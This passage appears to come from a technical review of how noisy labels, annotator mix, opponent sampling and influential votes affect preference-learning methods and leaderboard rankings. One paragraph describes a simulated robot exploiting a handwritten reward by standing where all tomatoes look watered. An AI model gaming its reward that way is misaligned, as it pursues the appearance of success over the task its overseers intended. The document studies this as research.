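Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, tested this case on recorded robot data with 100 to 500 human-labelled pairs per task. They reversed 20% of the labels, leaving ties alone, and trained eight seeds with each of four methods:

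- Preference Transformer fits a Bradley-Terry reward model.
- Preference Transformer with denoising does the same but drops up to 30% of the labels, choosing those that fit worst.
- Direct preference-based policy optimization (DPPO) has no reward model. It learns to predict preferences, applies the predictions to the whole dataset, and trains the policy towards the predicted winners.
- Similarity as Reward Alignment (SARA), the method the paper introduces, separates the winners from the losers and forgets which ones were paired. A network learns a summary of the winning set, and a trajectory's reward at each step is its similarity to that summary.

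DPPO, a different method from DPO, is closer to an unaggregated method than the others, but its preference predictor is still trained with a Bradley-Terry loss.

The next table shows these results beside Yu's. Rajaram and colleagues report returns averaged over six tasks, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

| Study | Method | Task | Flip rate | Seeds | Original labels | After flips |
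|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu | Win rate | LunarLander | 25% | 10 | 262 | 70 |
| Yu | Win rate with critic | LunarLander | 25% | 10 | 258 | 259 |
| Yu | Win rate with critic | Acrobot | 25% | 10 | −86 | −101 |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Preference Transformer | Six tasks | 20% | 8 | 76.8 | 67.0 |
| Rajaram and colleagues | With denoising | Six tasks | 20% | 8 | 75.4 | 71.3 |
| Rajaram and colleagues | DPPO | Six tasks | 20% | 8 | 69.5 | 55.3 |
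| Rajaram and colleagues | SARA | Six tasks | 20% | 8 | 77.8 | 77.7 |

Returns from different tasks have different units, so only rows for the same task or set of tasks are directly comparable. Among the methods that Rajaram and colleagues tested, DPPO lost the most and SARA lost almost nothing.

Nearly all of DPPO's average loss came from one hopping-robot task whose data included expert demonstrations, where its return fell from 108 to 29. On the other five tasks it lost only 1.2 points on average. Preference Transformer's largest loss was on another hopping dataset, from 74 to 50. Most of the remaining changes were small compared with the variation between seeds. On the task where DPPO lost the most, SARA's return rose from 80 to 85 after the flips, but the standard deviations were 48 and 17, so the rise is little evidence of improvement.

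Rajaram and colleagues report that SARA's returns under noise were on average 31% higher than those of the other methods. The average covers 18 comparisons (three methods on six tasks). Leaving out the comparison with DPPO on the expert hopping task, where DPPO failed, reduces it to 21%.

SARA's stability probably comes from treating the winners as a set. A flipped label puts a bad trajectory among the winners and a good one among the losers, but if 20% of the labels are wrong, most of each set is still right. The network also gets a new mixture of trajectories each time, which makes it hard to memorize individual mistakes. The disadvantage is that SARA discards which trajectory beat which.

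### When the return hides the damage

A stable return doesn't always mean that a method learned the right thing from noisy labels. On the walking task with expert data, all four of these methods scored between 108 and 110 with or without flipped labels, so returns on such a task can't be used to tell which methods are robust.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out a more serious problem with D4RL, the collection of recorded data that these experiments used. Earlier work found that algorithms for learning from recorded data can produce good policies on D4RL even when the reward is random, always zero or the negative of the correct one. The algorithms avoid actions that are missing from the data, and when the data contain mostly competent behaviour, staying close to it is enough to do well. SARA's robustness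 may therefore be partly due to the tasks. They can't fully explain it, though, because some of the other methods lost return on the same data.

Choi and colleagues built new test tasks to avoid this. Their own method inserts each new trajectory into a ranked list by comparing it first with the middle trajectory, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. It then trains a reward model on every pair that the list implies. This saves labels but can multiply errors. Suppose a new trajectory is better than all 99 in the list, but a wrong label places it below the middle one. Even if every later label is correct, that one error produces 50 wrong pairs, because the new trajectory ends up below 50 that it should beat.

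They report that the method is nevertheless robust to noisy feedback. The kind of error probably matters here too. A judge who makes mistakes only on close calls will rarely rank the best trajectory below a middling one, whereas independent flips reverse that comparison as often as any other.

### Noisier annotators

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the annotator's consistency instead of flipping labels at a fixed rate. Their method starts with a handwritten reward and uses comparisons to correct it. In the test, a simulated robot has to water tomatoes, but it can exploit the handwritten reward by standing in a spot that makes all the tomatoes look watered.

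Raising the annotator's noise temperature from 1 to 1.1, which lowers a 90% win probability only to 88%, made no difference to the policy's return. Doubling the temperature, which lowers the same probability to 75%, reduced the return.

With unlimited labels, even the doubled temperature should be harmless, because it halves every difference in the fitted reward without changing which policy has the highest reward. Like Yu's flips, it only made that policy harder to find. The damage must come from the limited number of labels or from the penalties that keep the correction small.

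The main experiments, which had no added noise beyond the Bradley-Terry draws, show a related sensitivity. Reward models that learned from scratch sometimes produced worse policies as they received more comparisons, and returns rose and fell from one round to the next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that small changes in the reward could greatly change the policy's performance. They warn that this makes such methods impractical when nobody can check the policy against the true reward, because there is no way to know which round's policy to keep.

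### Language models with a third of the labels changed

Aouad and colleagues ran the experiment closest to ordinary chatbot training, in which random Bradley-Terry draws changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. With correct labels, the highest true reward they could reach followed a curve equal to a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the results with correct labels and 95.1% with the changed labels.

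Those percentages describe only the shape of the curve, so noise could lower the reward at every value of M and still leave a good fit. The result therefore doesn't show that a third of the labels can change without lowering the reward. A Bradley-Terry draw also changes mostly labels on close pairs, and errors of that kind did little harm on LunarLander.

If the curve is right, noise that makes nine tenths of the labels in a large dataset useless would remove a fairly small part of the gain. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 30,000 lowers √(log M) only from 3.55 to 3.21.

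Aouad and colleagues' theory also covers noisy labels. The proof scores each response by its Borda count, the share of its comparisons that it won, and shows that the reward lost to noise shrinks towards zero as the number of responses grows. The experiments used Bradley-Terry reward models instead, and trained no policy. For each prompt, Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses and either chose the highest-scoring one or reweighted them all by exp(score / temperature). This closely approximates the ideal policy and avoids the optimization problems that may have caused the collapse in Yu's experiments.

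Rajaram and colleagues describe work by Sun, Shen and Ton, who trained a classifier to predict whether a language model's response would be preferred, without seeing the response it was compared with. This prediction estimates the response's average win probability against the opponents in the data, which is its Borda count. The classifier did better than Bradley-Terry models when more than 10% of the labels were wrong. This agrees with the calculation that flipped labels shrink large Bradley-Terry gaps more than large Borda gaps. However, the classifier's output can differ from a Borda count if it fits the data poorly.

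### A test of all three approaches

None of these experiments applies the same perturbation to Borda counts, Bradley-Terry scores and an unaggregated method, and none of them trains a policy with DPO. The studies also differ in their tasks, flip rates and supply of labels, so we can't combine their results into a ranking of the three approaches.

A direct test could use 1,000 prompts with eight responses each and have a large reward model label all 28 pairs per prompt several times. Labeling every pair avoids differences that arise when responses are compared with different alternatives. Repeating the labels also keeps the Bradley-Terry scores finite, as long as the labels naturally disagree some of the time. The experimenter would then train four policies on the same labels, using Borda counts, a Bradley-Terry reward model, DPO and IPO. Their temperatures should give all four the same KL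 divergence from the starting policy before any perturbation.

Each method would next be trained on the same wrong labels, at flip rates of 5%, 10% and 25%, with errors that are independent, concentrated near ties or caused by position bias. Using ten seeds for each combination of method, flip rate and error type, and ten for each method on the original labels, would take 400 training runs. The main result would be the KL divergence between policies trained on the original and altered labels, minus the divergence between runs that differ only in their seeds. The large reward model's score would show whether the change did any harm.

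In theory, DPO should change as much as the Bradley-Terry policy, and IPO as much as the Borda policy. If DPO and the reward model changed by different amounts, the cause would have to be the networks or the optimizer. Repeating the runs with a fixed KL budget instead of a fixed temperature would show how much of the difference is only a loss of sharpness.

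## Changing who is asked, what is compared and which labels are kept

Changes to the data set can change the learned policy even when every label is sincere. A developer might recruit more annotators from one country, sample responses from a newer model or throw away a batch of old comparisons. These changes aren't labeling errors, so correcting for a flip rate doesn't help.

### Who is asked

If annotators have different goals, each group's weight is proportional to the number of labels it supplies. Lin and Brown worked out how large one group's share of the labels must be before its ranking alone determines the order of the learned scores.

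Write |T| for the number of trajectories and p for the group's share of the labels. Suppose the group ranks trajectory i above trajectory j, with N others in between. If each trajectory also counts as one of its own opponents, the group's own labels put i's Borda count ahead by at least (N + 1)/|T|. The other groups can put j ahead by at most (|T| − 1)/|T|. So i stays ahead if p(N + 1) is greater than (1 − p)(|T| − 1), which rearranges to

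p > (|T| − 1) / (N + |T|)

For the group to decide the whole order, this has to hold for every pair that the groups disagree about, so the pair with the smallest N sets the threshold. The smallest N is always zero, because two different rankings must disagree about at least one pair of neighbouring trajectories. The guarantee therefore needs a share above 1 − 1/|T|, which is two thirds for three trajectories and 99% for 100.

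The earlier example of a response that wins every head-to-head vote but loses on Borda count shows the threshold at work. A majority ranks three trajectories X, Y, Z and everyone else ranks them Y, Z, X. If the majority's share is p, the counts are

X: p

Y: 1 − p/2

Z: (1 − p)/2

X overtakes Y when p exceeds two thirds, as the theorem predicts. If judges compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry scores give the same order.

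The order changes abruptly at the threshold, but the policy changes only gradually unless the temperature is very low. For a Borda policy at a temperature of 0.202, raising the majority's share from 65% to 70% raises X's probability from 45% to 54%.

A much smaller share is often enough. Lin and Brown also give a tighter bound for rankings without ties, and it falls to one half when two groups hold exactly opposite rankings, however many trajectories there are. If 80% of labels come from people who rank X, Y, Z and 20% from people who rank Z, Y, X, the counts for X, Y and Z are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The counts would be the same if everyone ranked X, Y, Z and 20% of their labels were flipped.

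Changing the mix of annotators cannot reverse a preference that every annotator shares. Lin and Brown apply this to safety. If every annotator prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one, the learned scores preserve that ranking, given unlimited data.

Their experiments tested both predictions with simulated annotators. In a task called Run, a ball has to roll between two walls. The majority group favoured standing still and supplied 10,000 sets of 16 comparisons, while the minority group favoured rolling fast and supplied 1,000. Both groups penalised crossing the walls. The reward model learned to score safe trajectories above unsafe ones, but it also scored the majority's preferred trajectories well above the minority's. An experiment with a simulated running robot gave the same result when most labels favoured one direction.

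Lin and Brown then trained policies for new tasks whose rewards ignored safety. One approach added the reward model's score to the new task's reward, using ten different weights. The other, their own method, learned a separate behaviour for each goal it inferred from the labels, and the policy for the new task could only switch between those behaviours. The table shows averages over six tasks and, for the combined reward, over all ten weights. A reward of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches a policy trained with the true safety penalty. A safety cost of 1 matches a policy trained on the task reward alone.

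| Training data for the new task | Method | Reward, balanced labels | Reward, unbalanced | Safety cost, balanced | Safety cost, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Combined reward | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Recorded | Separate behaviours | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| New interaction | Combined reward | 1.15 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| New interaction | Separate behaviours | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

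When the reward model had most of the weight, the policies stayed safe but did well only on tasks that resembled the majority's goal.

The fall in average reward on recorded data, from 1.07 to 0.93, is less convincing than it looks because about four fifths of it comes from one swimming robot, whose reward dropped from 1.29 to 0.61. That task had four groups of annotators, so the balanced data contained 20,000 sets and the unbalanced data only 13,000. Some of the drop may come from having fewer labels. With new interaction, the reward fell on five of the six tasks, which is better evidence that the mix of annotators matters. Each result averages three seeds.

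### What is compared

Suppose X is a very polite answer and Y a very accurate one, and people are evenly split between them. Of the other two answers, U is rude and V is full of errors. X does best against the rude answer and Y does best against the inaccurate one:

| | Against U | Against V |
|---|---|---|
| X wins | 90% | 60% |
| Y wins | 60% | 90% |

U and V are also evenly matched. No Bradley-Terry scores fit these figures, because X and Y would need equal scores and would then have to do equally well against U.

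Both answers in each comparison are now drawn independently. X and Y each make up a quarter of the draws, and only the shares of U and V change. The Borda counts weight opponents by how often they appear and treat an answer drawn against itself as half a win. The Bradley-Terry scores of U and V are set to zero, and the policy starts from equal probabilities.

| | U 40%, V 10% | U 10%, V 40% |
|---|---|---|
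| Borda count, X | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Borda count, Y | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Bradley-Terry score, X | 1.32 | 0.90 |
| Bradley-Terry score, Y | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| Bradley-Terry policy, X, T = 1 | 46% | 30% |
| Bradley-Terry policy, Y, T = 1 | 30% | 46% |

Both methods reverse the order of X and Y, although nobody has changed their mind about any pair. The two methods must produce the same ranking here because independent draws give every answer the same mix of opponents.

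DPO has no separate scores, but it inherits the problem. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that, with enough data, the responses whose probability DPO raises most are those with the highest Borda counts against the sampled opponents. Their example has two equally large groups of annotators and three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
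|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Each group's choices follow its own Bradley-Terry model, and judges see responses 1 and 2 equally often. DPO ranks response 2 above response 1 when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but reverses that order when the share is 4%.

The order does reverse, but the two responses are almost tied. By Borda count, response 2 goes from 0.001 ahead to 0.0002 behind, so only a policy at a very low temperature would change noticeably. The effect is larger for the polite and accurate answers because their records against U and V differ so much.

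Noisier annotators can also reverse the ranking of these two responses, because the groups don't share one set of Bradley-Terry scores. When all three responses are sampled equally often, doubling the noise temperature moves response 2 ahead of response 1. This improves the ranking, since response 2 has the higher average reward (5 against 4.5). At the lower temperature, both groups choose almost deterministically, so the strength of the second group's preference for response 2 has little effect.

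Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal using a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people with no leaning, then calculated Borda counts for the four possible answers. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability to different answers changed which had the highest count.

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study how much sampling alone can change a policy. They focus on IPO, whose ideal policy is the Borda policy against the sampled opponents. For any number of responses above two, they construct preferences with a clear best-to-worst order in which the choice of sampling can put the best response in any position except last. It can't come last because it wins at least half the time against any mix of opponents, while the average win rate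 of all the responses, weighted by how often each appears, is exactly one half.

Sampling can't change the order if preferences get stronger with distance in the ranking. This means that if A ranks above B and B above C, A's probability of beating C is at least as high as A's of beating B and B's of beating C. All Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy this condition. The running example also satisfies it, even after the perturbation, because the first probability is 98.8% and the other two are 80% and 90%.

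The probabilities can still change. Before the perturbation, IPO gives A a probability of 89.0% when judges see the three trajectories equally often. If they instead see A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, A's probability rises to 92.8% at the same temperature. DPO gives A 89.0% in both cases because the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, showing judges more of the better responses makes an IPO policy sharper.

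### When the policy supplies its own opponents

Many developers train in rounds, with the latest policy generating the next set of responses for judges to compare. Changing the policy therefore also changes what each response is compared against.

With circular preferences, the policy may never settle. Chen and colleagues consider three responses in a cycle, each beating the next with probability ½ + a. Their result implies that the policy keeps oscillating at temperatures below a/√3 if IPO starts every round from the same equal-probability policy and all comparisons come from the latest policy. This threshold is 0.058 when each response beats the next 60% of the time and 0.23 when it does so 90% of the time. Mixing in comparisons from a fixed source lowers the threshold.

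If each round also uses the latest policy as its starting policy, every round adds another (Borda gap)/T to the log-odds between two responses. A bias in the labels that persists for ten rounds is added ten times, and a gap too small to matter in one round can eventually dominate. When preferences get stronger with distance in the ranking, as above, and no two neighbouring responses have identical win probabilities, the policy ends up producing only the top response.

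Chen and colleagues ran 3,000 rounds on preferences constructed from human ratings of chatbot responses. The preferences included 118 circular cases and 4,924 that met the ordering condition. Staying closer to the latest policy, using more of its responses or lowering the temperature generally made the circular cases oscillate more and the ordered cases collapse further. They calculated the ideal policy at each step instead of training a language model, so the experiment tests the feedback loop without the complications of real optimization.

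### Which labels are kept

Most individual labels have little effect, but a few can have a large one. Suppose A beats B in 90 of 100 comparisons. Removing one of A's wins lowers the Bradley-Terry gap by 0.011, while removing one of A's losses raises it by 0.105. The loss has more effect because the model assigns it a probability of only 10%.

An influence estimate extends this calculation to a whole data set. It starts from the fitted scores and approximates how each one would change if a given label had slightly less weight. The estimate depends on how surprising the label is and how tightly the other comparisons constrain the scores. A single fit is enough to estimate the influence of every label.

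*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used such estimates to test leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, ranks the models by Bradley-Terry score. Huang and colleagues checked whether one model could overtake another, starting with the closest pairs. For each pair, they sorted the votes by estimated influence on the gap between the two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. The whole check took under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

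Removing two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed Chatbot Arena's top model. In both votes, one GPT-4 version lost to a much weaker model, and without them it overtook another GPT-4 version. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it rated the losing answer clearly better both times. This suggests the votes were unusual or careless, although another model's rating can't prove it.

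MT-Bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions, was far more stable. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 expert votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions probably explain the difference. But MT-Bench also has only six models, so it averages over 200 votes per pair, while Chatbot Arena, with 64 models, averages fewer than 30. This comparison can't separate the effect of having more votes per pair from the effects of the experts and the questions.

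The top-ranked competitor is also easier to displace when the runner-up is close. After Huang and colleagues deleted every vote involving Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two. Sports rankings can be just as fragile when the best teams are close. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top NBA team.

Removing votes at random has much less effect. Chatbot Arena's leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials that each removed 1% of the votes, or about 575. The leaders in the other data sets never changed. A confidence interval mainly measures this kind of random variation, so it can look reassuring even when the ranking depends on a few votes. The Arena also publishes a ranking in which models with overlapping intervals share a place, and removing 29 votes changed which models came first in that ranking.

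Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the method to reversed and added votes. The table shows how many votes had to change in each study to replace the top model.

| Data set | Votes | Removed, Huang and colleagues | Removed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
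| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, people | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so it has roughly twice the effect of removing the vote. The 179 removals for WebDev Arena therefore look far too high beside the 12 reversals, and the search probably missed a smaller set. All these counts are upper limits. Refitting confirms that a set of votes changes the leader, but a smaller set may exist, because several votes can have a large effect together even when none does alone.

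Moving a model above its rival in the ranking takes fewer changes than making it appear clearly better. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed about 13 times as many changes, on average, when the model's confidence interval also had to lie entirely above its rival's. They also removed whole models. Removing the most influential model in Chatbot Arena, along with its 6.2% of the votes, moved 28 others by up to ten places and changed five of the top ten. Removing a model resembles changing the opponents, because every model that faced it loses part of its record.

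In some data sets, changing a small share of the comparisons has little effect on the ranking. In *Perturbation Sensitivity of Maximum-Likelihood Pairwise Ranking in Computational Decision Systems*, Yao, Zheng and Long (2026) changed between 0.01% and 0.1% of the comparisons in two data sets and measured how far a chosen candidate moved in the ranking. With 100 candidates and observed preferences, it moved two places when 0.01% of the comparisons were changed and about 14 at 0.1%. With 30 candidates and artificial Bradley-Terry data, it moved one place at 0.1% and didn't move at lower rates.

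In the first data set, random changes moved the candidate as far as carefully chosen ones, which conflicts with the leaderboard results. The random method may still have picked mainly comparisons that could help the candidate. Yao and colleagues averaged only five runs, but the runs varied little, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### From a ranking of models to a policy

These audits measure rankings of finished models. None involved training a policy on the altered votes, and a fragile ranking doesn't necessarily mean a fragile policy. If removing two votes changes a score gap by 0.01, two nearly tied models can swap places. But by the general bound, a policy built on those scores would change by at most 0.0025 in total variation at a temperature of 1, and by at most 0.25 at a temperature of 0.01.

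A policy can also be sensitive to label changes even when the ranking is robust. In the running example with 100 labels per pair, B would overtake A only after about 89 of A's 90 wins over B were removed, so someone auditing the ranking would consider the data very robust. Yet reversing ten labels lowers A's probability by 9.5 percentage points under a Bradley-Terry policy at a temperature of 1.

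An audit of a policy therefore has to carry each label's influence through to the probabilities. If removing a label changes the score of trajectory X by a small amount d(X), then

change in π(X) ≈ π(X) × (d(X) − average of d) / T

where the average is over trajectories drawn from the policy. In the running example, removing one label in which B beat A raises A's probability by about 0.9 percentage points, while removing one in which A beat B lowers it by about 0.1. If a true reward is available, the change in expected return is approximately the covariance between the reward and d under the policy, divided by T.

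KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so two labels that push the policy in the same direction produce about four times the divergence of one, while two that push in opposite directions can cancel. The audit therefore has to add up the score changes before calculating the divergence.

Influence estimates are harder to trust for real reward models than for leaderboards. A leaderboard has a few dozen separate scores and often hundreds of votes on each model, while a reward network shares its parameters across all responses and may have only one label per pair. The calculation also needs the curvature of the training loss, which is too large to compute exactly for a big network and may be unreliable if training stopped early. An influence estimate can suggest which labels to remove, but confirming the effect requires retraining without them.

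### Checking a real data set

The checks below are ordered from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. The first three need only new scores for a sample of prompts and responses, and their results show which changes are worth testing with a full training run.

Researchers can first reweight the annotators, giving each known group the same total weight and then doubling one group's weight at a time to see which scores change. If the groups are unknown, researchers can leave out one annotator at a time, starting with the most active. Reweighting makes the scores noisier, so they need to compare any change with the sampling error. For example, giving equal total weight to a group with 10,000 labels and a group with 1,000 leaves about as much information as 3,600 equally weighted labels.

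The next step is to reweight the opponents while keeping the annotator weights fixed, because different groups may have judged different pairs. Each comparison's weight is the pair's target frequency divided by its observed frequency. Useful targets are equal frequencies and the frequencies that the current policy would produce. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, its scores should change only by sampling error, so a larger change also shows that the model fits badly. Borda counts can change even when the model fits well. Reweighting can't replace pairs that judges never compared, so important missing pairs need new labels.

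The next step is to estimate each label's influence on the policy's probabilities and remove the most influential 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, then compare the effect with removing the same numbers at random. Someone should read the influential labels before deciding what to do with them. They may be mistakes, but they may also be the only labels from a minority or the only link between two sets of responses, and deleting those permanently would make the data worse.

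The last step is to retrain on the original data and on the versions that changed the scores most, using several seeds for each, and measure the excess change in the policy. If the policy changes much more than the new scores predict, the cause may be the optimizer or responses that the scoring sample missed.
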